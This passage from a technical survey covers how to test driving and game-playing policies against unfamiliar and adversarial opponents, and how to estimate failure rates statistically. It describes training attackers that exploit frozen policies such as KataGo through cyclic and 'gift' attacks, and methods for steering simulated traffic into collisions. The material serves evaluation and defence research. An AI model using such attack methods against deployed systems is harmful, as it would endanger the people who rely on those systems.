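CAT's advantage over training on recorded traffic also depends on which attacks are used in testing. It reduces collisions by 34% under its own attacks, but by only 16% under rule-based attacks or SAGE's. The policy trained on recorded traffic collides at almost the same rate under CAT's attacks as under rule-based ones, so the rule-based attacks are not much harder in general. The CAT-trained policy therefore seems to have specialised to CAT's attacks, since its collision rate is nine points higher under rule-based ones.

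Part of this result is uncertain because the gap under CAT's attacks is five points, or three to four scenes out of 70, which is no larger than the CAT-trained policy's own spread. The gap under rule-based attacks is 9.6 points, about twice the spread of either policy. A larger test might show that the rule-trained policy does as well as the CAT-trained one in both columns.

The rule-trained policy also drives more slowly. In recorded traffic it averages 6.0 metres per second, compared with 7.2 for the CAT-trained policy and 9.3 for the SAGE-trained one. Under rule-based attacks it completes 56% of its route, compared with 63% for the CAT-trained policy and 66% for the SAGE-trained one. Dividing collisions by the share of the route completed gives roughly 0.53, 0.61 and 0.51 collisions per full route, respectively. On that measure the SAGE-trained policy does slightly better than the rule-trained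 one, even against the attacker the rule-trained policy was trained against.

The SAGE-trained policy also has the lowest worst-case rate across the attack columns, at 33.4%. The rule-trained policy's worst-case rate is 34.8%, and the difference is well within the spread. The SAGE-trained policy's good result against CAT is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the SAGE and CAT generators start from the same network, so the rule-based column is a better test of unfamiliar attacks.

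No policy in the experiment is safe against any of these attackers. The lowest collision rate in the attack columns is 29.3%.

The same problem affects language models. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained to resist one fixed family of attacks did not generalise to unseen attacks, while one trained on more varied attacks did.

### Self-play policies in unfamiliar traffic

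Unfamiliar drivers can cause trouble for a policy without being hostile. BehaviorBench, a benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, tests a policy in eight types of traffic. Four are IDM cars, log replay, copies of a self-play policy, and SMART, a network that imitates recorded human driving. Another three come from one self-play network that drives aggressively, normally or cautiously depending on the reward weights it receives. The eighth mixes these three styles in one scene.

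The next table compares a self-play policy with a rule-based planner in the benchmark's thousand interactive scenes. The planner generates 15 speed profiles with the IDM formula, simulates each for four seconds and follows the best. The ego car counts as at fault for a collision if, for example, it drives into a car ahead, but not if another car hits it from behind while it keeps its lane.

| Traffic | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: goals reached | Rule-based: at-fault collisions | Rule-based: goals reached |
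|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play copies | 0.5% | 97% | 0.9% | 31% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80% | 1.7% | 25% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 82% | 1.0% | 31% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 64% | 3.1% | 21% |
| Aggressive | 3.6% | 79% | 3.4% | 21% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 74% | 4.4% | 14% |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 70% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Mixed styles | 5.0% | 73% | 5.8% | 13% |

The self-play policy causes a collision in one scene out of 200 when it drives among copies of itself, and at least seven times as often in every other kind of traffic. Log replay is the hardest because the recorded cars never make room for the policy, whereas the copies in training did.

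Both planners cause more collisions in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. Cautious cars can block the road by yielding, and the rule-based planner cannot change lanes to get past them. It reaches its goal in only 9% of these scenes. A developer who held out only aggressive opponents for testing would miss these failures.

More self-play did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested copies of the policy saved during training, up to 10¹¹ steps, or about 320 years of driving at ten steps a second. The policy's rate of at-fault collisions stayed near zero when it drove among copies of itself. Among IDM cars, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap. The policies in this experiment all had fixed rewards, so the result may not apply to self-play with varied driving styles.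 Distelzweig and colleagues consider GigaFlow's varied rewards an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

Which planner scores higher depends on both the scenes and the traffic. BehaviorBench's main score is zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise depends on comfort and lane keeping. In the interactive scenes, the self-play policy scores higher than the rule-based planner in all eight types of traffic. In the thousand randomly chosen scenes, which are mostly routine, the rule-based planner scores higher with IDM cars, SMART, log replay and copies of the self-play policy, while the self-play policy scores higher with the three driving styles and their mixture.

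These scores give a lot of weight to reaching the goal. If the developer cares only about at-fault collisions, the rule-based planner looks better than the self-play policy in five of the eight rows of the table. But it fails to reach most of its goals, and a car can avoid at-fault collisions by not moving.

Some improvements carry over to unfamiliar opponents. The researchers built a combined planner that follows the rule-based planner unless all its proposals score zero, in which case it chooses among the self-play policy's most likely actions. It caused fewer collisions than the self-play policy alone in every type of traffic, in both sets of scenes. In the interactive scenes, the reduction ranged from 29% with cautious cars to 80% with IDM cars. The combined planner still caused a collision in 11.5% of the interactive scenes with log replay.

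### Replacing IDM with learned traffic

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) changed the traffic in an existing benchmark and kept the scenes and planners the same. They replaced IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model, a network trained on recorded driving that turns random noise into a plausible path in small steps. The model controls the cars most likely to interact with the ego car, while the others replay their recorded movements.

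Switching from IDM traffic to learned traffic reversed the order of two planners on a set of difficult scenes. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner described above, scored 75.2 out of 100 in IDM traffic, while Diffusion-Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers, scored 68.8. In the learned traffic, PDM-Closed scored 67.3 and Diffusion-Planner 75.7. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. These scores combine collisions with progress and comfort, so they do not show how much of the reversal concerns safety.

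Some evidence suggests that the learned traffic is more realistic. When the ego car repeated what the human driver had done in the difficult scenes, it scored 68.8 among IDM cars and 85.9 in the learned traffic. If ordinary human driving gets a low score on a benchmark, the other drivers in it probably behave strangely. In one example, an IDM car at a junction kept to the centre of its lane and turned into the ego car's path, while the learned car adjusted its turn.

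However, PDM-Closed and Diffusion-Planner each did better in the traffic that resembled its own driving, as the self-play policy did on BehaviorBench, so neither kind of traffic is a neutral test of the two. PDM-Closed generates its proposals with the IDM formula, so IDM cars drive much as it does. Diffusion-Planner and the learned traffic both use diffusion models to imitate recorded human driving. On the difficult scenes, four of the five planners that learned from human driving did better in the learned traffic than in the IDM traffic, and the fifth did slightly worse.

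### The same ranking with different crashes

Changing the traffic can also leave the ranking intact. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded scenes as three-dimensional models, so that camera-based planners could leave the recorded path and still receive images of the road. Four planners drove the same episodes twice, once with the other cars repeating the recording and once with those cars following their recorded paths until something blocked them, then braking according to the IDM formula.

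The planners came in the same order both times, although the differences between neighbours in the ranking were too small to be sure of. What changed was why they crashed:

| Collisions in 656 paired episodes | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Planner not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Planner at fault | 113 | 139 |

Almost all the collisions that disappeared were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed car drove into an ego car that was no longer where the human driver had been. A developer who counted every collision would have seen the rate fall from 47% to 23% even though the planners had not changed.

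At-fault collisions rose by four percentage points (95% interval −2 to +10). Because the interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that log replay under-counts the collisions a planner causes. The conclusion is still plausible, since a car hit from behind early in an episode can't cause a crash later.

The experiment also shows why a report of a paired comparison should include the variation between identical runs and account for shared scenes. When Li and colleagues repeated some runs without changing anything, the collision outcome changed in 5% to 6% of the episodes. A developer who makes a small change to the simulator and sees 3% of the outcomes flip therefore has no evidence that the change mattered. The 656 pairs also come from only 55 scenes, so they are not independent. An unusually difficult junction affects every episode that starts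 there, and a confidence interval that treats those episodes as unrelated will be too narrow.

The camera images are another source of error because they become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path. For each planner, the researchers set a limit beyond which they no longer trust the images. In reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened within the limit. The simulator may have partly caused the other 36%, which the researchers report separately. They also note that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

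### A gain across all eight traffic types

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improved a self-play policy's score in every type of traffic on BehaviorBench. The original policy had trained for 100 billion steps with varied reward weights. It failed mostly by running out of time, often because it kept waiting for a gap.

When a car fails in training, CounterPlay returns to an earlier moment at which the value network still predicted a fairly good result, and the car tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. The method keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner. The retry must also succeed a second time with new random numbers. The policy then learns to imitate the successful retries while keeping its normal reward weights as input.

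A further billion steps of this training raised the average score from 58.5 to 66.6 in interactive scenes and from 66.8 to 75.9 in random scenes. The same amount of extra self-play raised the averages to only 58.7 and 68.2. CounterPlay scored higher in all 16 combinations of scenes and traffic. In the interactive scenes, its lead over extra self-play ranged from 5.7 points in cautious traffic to 10.0 with log replay. The averages varied by less than a point between three training seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

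Four of the eight columns are weaker tests, because the network that CounterPlay starts from also controls the cars in them. The retries also use the benchmark's own cautious, normal and aggressive settings. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, as the largest gains came with log replay, IDM and SMART, which are unrelated to that network.

CounterPlay also helped the policy finish drives more than it helped it avoid crashes. In the interactive scenes, CounterPlay succeeded in 46% of the cases where the original policy had run out of time, while extra self-play succeeded in 5%. Averaged over the eight types of traffic, the original policy caused a collision in 3.75% of episodes. CounterPlay reduced this to 2.57%, and extra self-play reduced it further, to 2.17%.

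Wei and colleagues have good evidence that their method, CounterPlay, raises the driving score in all eight types of traffic. Whether it also causes fewer collisions than extra self-play depends on the driving style that the developer selects for the finished policy. With the aggressive setting, CounterPlay caused collisions in 1.92% of episodes, compared with 3.12% for extra self-play.

### The designer still chose the opponents

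Held-out types are absent from training, but the person who designs the test still has to think of them. A developer who never thinks of a driver speeding up to close a gap will leave that driver out of both training and testing. The policy can then do well against every type tested and still fail the first time it meets such a driver.

Running more episodes doesn't help predict how a policy will perform with a new type of driver, because the eight traffic types on BehaviorBench are not a random sample of all the ways people drive. The interval around the result in one column applies only to more episodes with the same type of driver, so none of the intervals covers a ninth type.

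The columns can also share a gap unrelated to driving style. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements. If a policy had learned to drive around a red light, as the one in Tartu did, none of the eight columns would show it.

Averaging the columns also requires choosing how to weight them. Wei and colleagues tested a method that anchors self-play to human driving data. In the interactive scenes, it had the same average score as extra self-play, 58.69, but scored six points lower in IDM traffic and three points higher in SMART traffic. If the average gave more weight to IDM traffic and less to SMART traffic, extra self-play would score higher.

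Unless one policy does better against every type of opponent, the choice between two policies depends on the mix of opponents they will face. If we take the figures for CAT's attacks and rule-based attacks at face value, the rule-trained policy collides less often than the CAT-trained one only when more than about 34% of the attacks are rule-based. These figures don't measure how common either kind of attack is on a road.

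The held-out columns also become less useful as developers use them to choose policies. If a developer trains 20 policies, tests them all against SMART and releases the one with the fewest collisions, that policy's result against SMART will tend to look better than it would in a fresh test. The developer then needs another type of opponent for the final check.

Finally, a policy can pass all these tests because none of the opponents was searching for its particular weakness. IDM cars, replayed cars and self-play copies behave in ways fixed without reference to the policy under test. CAT and SAGE target the ego car, but they choose from paths that a network trained on ordinary human driving rates as likely. An opponent that can train against the frozen policy for millions of steps may find failures that no fixed list of driving styles would expose.

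## Training a new opponent against the finished policy

Training a hostile driver against a finished policy is the most direct way to find out what such a driver could do to it. The developer freezes the ego policy, rewards a new adversary whenever the ego agent fails, and trains the adversary for as long as the budget allows. The aim is to approximate the best response, which is the opponent that does the most harm to that particular policy.

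### Running the test

The result depends on how hard the attacker tries, so the developer has to record more than in a test against IDM traffic:

1. Freeze the ego policy together with everything that will run alongside it, such as a search procedure or an emergency brake.
2. State what the attacker can see. With black-box access, it only observes how the ego agent behaves. With grey-box access, it can also feed the ego network any input and read the output. With white-box access, it has the network's weights.
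3. State what the attacker may do. In a board game it may make any legal move, but in traffic the developer has to decide, for example, how hard it may brake.
4. Set a budget in training steps or computing time, including the cost of any earlier attacker that the new one starts from.
5. Train several attackers, some from random weights and some from attackers that beat earlier policies.
6. Measure at regular intervals how often each attacker makes the ego agent fail, and plot the highest rate so far against the effort spent.
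7. Run the best attacker again in fresh episodes, because the best of fifty saved versions was probably also a little lucky.

The plot matters because it distinguishes a policy that an attacker can break in a day from one that takes a year to break, even if both end up failing in 80% of episodes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines one kind of robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins at a given rate, and often expresses it as a share of the computing used to train the defender. In a symmetric game, a copy of the defender wins half the time, so reaching a 50% win rate never requires more than 100% of the defender's training computing.

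### Why a failed attack proves little

Let Σ be the set of attackers that the rules of the test allow. For any attacker σ̂ in Σ,

F(π, σ̂) ≤ max over σ in Σ of F(π, σ)

The right-hand side is the worst-case failure rate that an absolute claim over Σ has to bound. If the developer finds an attacker that makes the policy fail in 30% of episodes, the worst case is at least 30% (apart from sampling error), and any claim that it is lower is false.

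Exploitability is this worst-case rate minus the lowest worst-case rate that any policy could achieve. In Go, if the players swap colours and there are no draws, a perfect player loses at most half its games to anyone. An attacker that wins 97% of games therefore shows that the defender's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. In traffic, nobody knows what failure rate a perfect driver could guarantee, so reporting the failure rate itself is simpler.

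The inequality gives no upper limit. If the attacker fails, the policy may be robust, or the attacker may have had too little training, a poor algorithm or an unlucky start. Suppose the only way to make a merging car crash is to brake and then accelerate with exactly the right timing, and an untrained attacker does this by chance once in a million episodes. After 100,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that it has never earned a reward and so has had nothing to learn from. The developer would see zero reward throughout training, as they would with a policy that nobody could crash.

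### From robots to Go

The humanoid blocker that won 86% of its games without standing up was the first attack of this kind. Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against that blocker. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) recounts that the retrained runner could handle the blocker, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker that beat it. The retrained runner also did worse than before against an ordinary opponent.

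Those robots were not very good at their game, so a much stronger policy might have resisted the attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

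The attacker had grey-box access and could only make legal moves. It played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost almost every game, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

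The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo had used. The researchers then blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and trained an attacker again.

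The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to respond to the danger. This cyclic attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, or about 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate. Amateurs can easily beat the attacker, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo without being a strong player.

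### Patching KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the self-play games to start from hand-written positions that contained such rings. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks never lost to the original attacker. A report based on that result alone could have said that training had cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 0%, but this was established only for that attacker.

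Tseng and colleagues continued training the attacker against the patched KataGo. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and the extra training took 8% of the computing used for the defence. The attacker still won by capturing rings, with only a slight variation. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

Another attacker started training from an early version that had not yet discovered rings, to encourage it to find a different attack. It learned to set up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot make the recapture it needs, because the rules forbid repeating a position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

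The attacker's training went badly wrong twice. First, it learned to drag games out, and 59% of them reached the move limit. The researchers stopped this by scoring such games as losses. Later, the attacker's win rate collapsed when they doubled KataGo's search too soon, and recovered when they reversed the change. If they had given up then, KataGo would have looked much harder to beat than it was.

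In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the newer cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to adapt an older attacker, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the May network. The adapted attacker beat that network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

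### Nine rounds of attack and defence

One set of patches might be too narrow, so Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levelled off. The researchers then froze the defender and continued training the attacker against it. The attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences.

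The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The ninth attacker, which trained against this defender, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A new attacker trained without access to any of the earlier defenders won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute.

In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did poorly whenever the defender used more than a little search. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier defenders even when they searched a lot. A developer who stopped after one of those three rounds might have wrongly announced that their Go program was robust. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck in local optima.

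The defence also made the policy weaker against its original version. With 4,096 visits each, the unpatched KataGo that the defender started from won 66% of games against it. A retrained policy may also not learn the defence. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in the strategy game StarCraft II, retraining agents against three fixed attackers did not converge and made the agents significantly worse at their normal task.

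### What the defences improved

The table gives results from Tseng and colleagues. The computing for each attacker includes any earlier attacker that it started from.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
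| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |

At 4,096 visits, none of the new attackers did as well against a defended network as the original did against unpatched KataGo. The fresh attacker is the most encouraging case, because its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits and stopped improving with more training. But at 256 visits, it won over 60% of games after only 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker needed to beat unpatched KataGo. The defence therefore increased the compute needed for an attack only when the defender also searched a lot.

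More search makes any Go program stronger, so a drop in the attacker's win rate when the defender searches more doesn't by itself show that the defender has detected the trap. Tseng and colleagues compared each attacker with a copy of the defender that used a fixed amount of search. The defender needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat its own copy, even though these attackers play Go poorly.

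Another idea was to change the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that spans the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After further training against it, the attacker won 78%, even though the program used 128 times as much search.

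This is a reason for caution about a later result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two kinds of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 published games. The attacker in those games had trained against KataGo, so the 24% is the same kind of figure as the 2.5% above and doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

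### Populations, measured by the attacker's effort

Attacks on KataGo take a lot of computation, so few groups can repeat them many times. Czempin and Gleave used two much smaller games, which let them train fifteen attackers against each kind of defence. They asked whether a policy trained against a population of opponents was harder to attack than one trained by self-play.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. The defenders trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for up to 50 million. An attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a defender trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform one trained against a population of 80 opponents.

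However, each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the defender, so the defence took 81 times as much training as the defender alone. It doubled the training an attacker needs, but that amount fell from about 60% of the defender's total to under 2%, which is a poor bargain if both sides pay the same for computing. Czempin and Gleave reply that developers often have far more computing than attackers and can limit how many practice games an outsider gets.

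The ranking of the defences also depends on when the attackers stop training. With longer training, attackers eventually outperformed the population-trained defenders on average, while the attackers of self-play defenders began to get worse after 20 million steps. By the end, the self-play defenders looked more robust, probably because attacker training was unstable. A real attacker would keep its best version, which is the reason for plotting the highest failure rate reached so far.

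In the other game, Simple Push, one player tries to reach a landmark that only its opponent can identify. Training against two opponents made the first player significantly more robust, and adding more brought little benefit. In the original game, every attack on self-play policies failed until the researchers added a channel for sending tokens that had no effect on movement or score. With 50 tokens to choose from, attackers learned to confuse the other player, although a perfect player would ignore the tokens. Inputs that its designers consider harmless can therefore make a policy vulnerable.

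### A defence with a proof

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, claim a provable lower limit on performance against any attacker. They argue that repeated rounds of attack and defence need not converge even in simple games, and search instead for a Nash equilibrium. Their method keeps several policies for each player. At each step, it finds the strongest available opponent for each policy and trains the policy against it. For the resulting pair (π₁*, π₂*), they prove that

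V(π₁, π₂*) − ε ≤ V(π₁*, π₂*) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂) + ε for all π₁ and π₂

V is the first player's expected total reward, and ε is an error that shrinks as training collects more episodes. The right-hand inequality guarantees that, whatever policy π₂ an attacker trains, the first player's expected reward is at most ε below what it gets against its own training partner.

The theorem assumes a game with exactly two players who move at the same time, where one player's gain equals the other's loss. It also assumes that the learning rate is bounded and the learned estimate of V is smooth. Guo and colleagues say the guarantee does not carry over to games with alternating moves, such as Go, and they leave games with more players to future work. Traffic on most roads violates the two-player condition. It also violates the condition on gains and losses, because both drivers lose in a crash.

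The theorem also guarantees convergence only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how close a particular network is to equilibrium when training stops. The experiments do support the method. In six simulated games, including the one with the runner and the blocker, newly trained attackers did no better on average than the defender's own training partner. But as usual with such tests, a stronger attacker might have succeeded.

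Guo and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect equilibrium doesn't guarantee a particular win rate. In the runner-and-blocker game, one of their trained players won only 24% of games against its partner. If the pair were exactly at equilibrium, the theorem would guarantee this player a win rate of at least 24% against any attacker. An absolute safety claim needs a limit low enough for the intended use, which some games or traffic situations may not allow.

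### Attacks fitted to a driving planner

Driving researchers more often search for a harmful path in each scene than train an attacker for millions of steps. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such search system, E2. It generates each scene with a diffusion model of ordinary traffic and steers a few chosen cars towards a collision with the ego car during generation. A penalty for departing from ordinary traffic limits how far it steers them.

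The attack used the same settings against three planners. One follows lanes using hand-written rules, one uses the IDM formula, and the third, BITS, is partly learned.

| Planner | Runs with a collision failure | Front impact | Side impact | Rear impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-following rules | 51% | 11% | 43% | 29% | 2.1 m/s |
| IDM | 51% | 26% | 25% | 26% | 2.2 m/s |
| BITS | 26% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 19.7 m/s |

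The first two planners have the same failure rate, but the lane-following planner is mostly hit from the side, probably because it holds its lane when another car cuts in, while the IDM planner's collisions are spread evenly across impact types. The impact columns add up to more than the failure rate, so a run can apparently count under more than one type.

BITS fails half as often, but its collisions happen at about nine times the speed, and so with roughly 80 times the kinetic energy for the same vehicles. A developer who cared about injuries might well rank it last. The test also seems to have been small, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/35. The difference between 51% and 26% may be only 18 failed runs against nine.

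The failure rate depends on the attacker's limits as much as on the planner. When the researchers guided the traffic only towards realistic driving, collision failures occurred in 4% of runs. The rate was 51% with both realism and attack guidance, and 88% with attack guidance alone. A failure rate "under adversarial traffic" therefore means little unless the report also states what the adversary was allowed to do.

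An attack can also erase the difference between two planners. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested UniAD and VAD on 500 recorded traffic segments. Both planners turn camera images directly into a planned path. The researchers recorded the planner's path as it drove among replayed cars, then picked an attack path for one other car from 32 forecast paths. They picked it much as CAT does, but added a penalty for jerky driving.

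Without the attack, UniAD completed 87% of the segments and VAD 81%. With it, UniAD completed 40% and VAD 41%. UniAD lost its lead in completion, but the one-point difference is about five segments, too few to show that VAD is better under attack. UniAD stayed slightly ahead on the overall driving score. The attacker had only 32 paths to choose from and one recorded drive to aim at, so it was probably far from a best response, and either planner could do much worse against a stronger attacker.

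### Other drivers are not trying to cause a crash

Very few road users want a collision, and none has practised for millions of episodes against the same car. An unrestricted attacker can also ram the ego car, and no planner could avoid the crash. A developer can restrict the attacker to address these problems, but each restriction rules out some failures that could happen on a road.

E2, like Geng and colleagues, favours paths that are likely under a model of recorded traffic. This excludes absurd attacks, but if the recordings contain no driver who speeds up to block a merge, the attacker will probably avoid the behaviour the developer most needs to test.

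Another restriction is to count only preventable collisions. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier work by Kuutti and colleagues, who found that driving policies trained by imitation were vulnerable even under this restriction. The policy could clearly do better in such cases. But the developer has to define which collisions a competent driver could have prevented, and the result leaves out unavoidable crashes, which still injure people and count towards the failure rate in deployment.

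A third approach requires the attacker to act in its own interest. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) allows an attacker only if its policy is the best reply to at least one policy that the other agent might have. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Ramming is never the best reply, so the rule forbids it. Keeping right is the best reply to a car that keeps right, so the attacker may do this even against an ego car that always keeps left, and the ego car can learn from that failure. The rule excludes drivers who are drunk, distracted or malicious, because they don't act in their own interest.

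Adaptive stress testing, one of the reinforcement-learning approaches that Geng and colleagues cite, looks for the most likely failure instead of the most harmful opponent. If x₁ to x_T are the actions of the other road users and p is a model of how they normally behave, it solves

max over x₁, …, x_T of p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(x_T | s_T), where the episode must end in a failure

The attacker gets a reward of log p(x_t | s_t) at each step and a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. One action with probability 0.001 therefore lowers the total reward less than five actions with probability 0.1 each, because the product of the five is only 0.00001. This produces a concrete and fairly believable crash, which helps a developer decide what to fix first.

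The method can miss the worst case, because an opponent that causes a crash every time may behave too strangely to be found. It also doesn't measure how often the policy fails. Suppose the most likely crash sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 other crash sequences each have a probability of one in ten million. The total probability of a crash is then about 100 times that of the most likely sequence, and preventing that sequence would remove only about 1% of the crashes.

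## Estimating or proving an absolute failure rate

An attacker that makes the ego agent crash proves that a crash is possible, but doesn't show how often crashes will happen. To get a failure rate, a developer can count failures in a test, prove from assumptions about other drivers that certain crashes can't happen, or release the car and record its crashes. Each method gives an absolute figure, but the figure holds only for certain traffic.

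### What a clean test allows

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

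If a developer runs 1,000 nine-second scenes (two and a half hours of driving) without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is 0.3% per scene. An hour contains 400 such scenes, so the test can't rule out a rate of 1.2 collisions per hour.

A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The developer can't get back to 3/n by fixing the fault and running the same scenes again, because the fix may work only in those scenes. Repeating scenes also adds little evidence if the outcome depends mostly on the scene. In that case, 1,000 clean runs that use 50 scenes 20 times each give little more evidence than 50 clean trials, which bound the failure rate at about 6%.

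### Hundreds of millions of miles

Traffic deaths are so rare that the same arithmetic gives very long test distances. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match American drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All distances below assume 95% confidence.

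| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car with a 20% lower rate is better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

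The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distances in the last row also give the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the car is 20% better. If the car were only 5% better, the distance needed to test the death rate would rise to 215 billion miles.

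*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection is correct for cars that are much safer than humans. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, the formula behind the last row gives 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a perfect record needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. The figure of 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement doesn't change much, because the car would be involved in nearly 100 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

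Another objection is that developers don't start from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system safety mailing list, argues that they take many precautions before a car drives, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose inspection and simulation justify 90% confidence that a car has one fatal crash per billion miles, and the only alternative is one per 10 million miles. After 30 million miles without a fatal crash, the probability of the worse rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. By the rule of three alone, the same miles would only just exclude the worse rate at 95% confidence. But the stronger conclusion depends on the initial 90%, which developers have to justify with other evidence.

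### Making rare failures common

In a simulator, the developer can choose how often dangerous drivers appear and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. As before, let p(x) be the probability that the policy fails when it meets x, an opponent together with a starting situation. If the developer draws test episodes from another distribution, q, instead of from μ, then

F(π, μ) = Σₓ μ(x) · p(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [μ(x)/q(x)] · p(x)

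To estimate the failure rate under μ, the developer runs n episodes from q, gives each failure the weight μ(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides the total by n.

For example, suppose one merge in 10,000 involves an unyielding driver, and the policy crashes in half of those merges and in no others. The true crash rate is 0.005%, and a developer who runs 1,000 ordinary merges has a 95% chance of seeing no crash at all. If q instead puts an unyielding driver in half of the merges, the developer will see about 250 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and

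250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005

This is the correct rate, with a standard error of about 5% of its value. The developer would need 6.7 million ordinary merges to get the same precision.

The method misses any failure that q never produces. It also becomes unreliable in long episodes, because the ratios at each step multiply. Suppose an opponent takes some action half the time under μ and 60% of the time under q. After 90 such choices, the weights vary so much that 1,000 episodes are about as informative as 25 ordinary ones. The developer therefore has to change the opponents' behaviour only at the few moments that matter.

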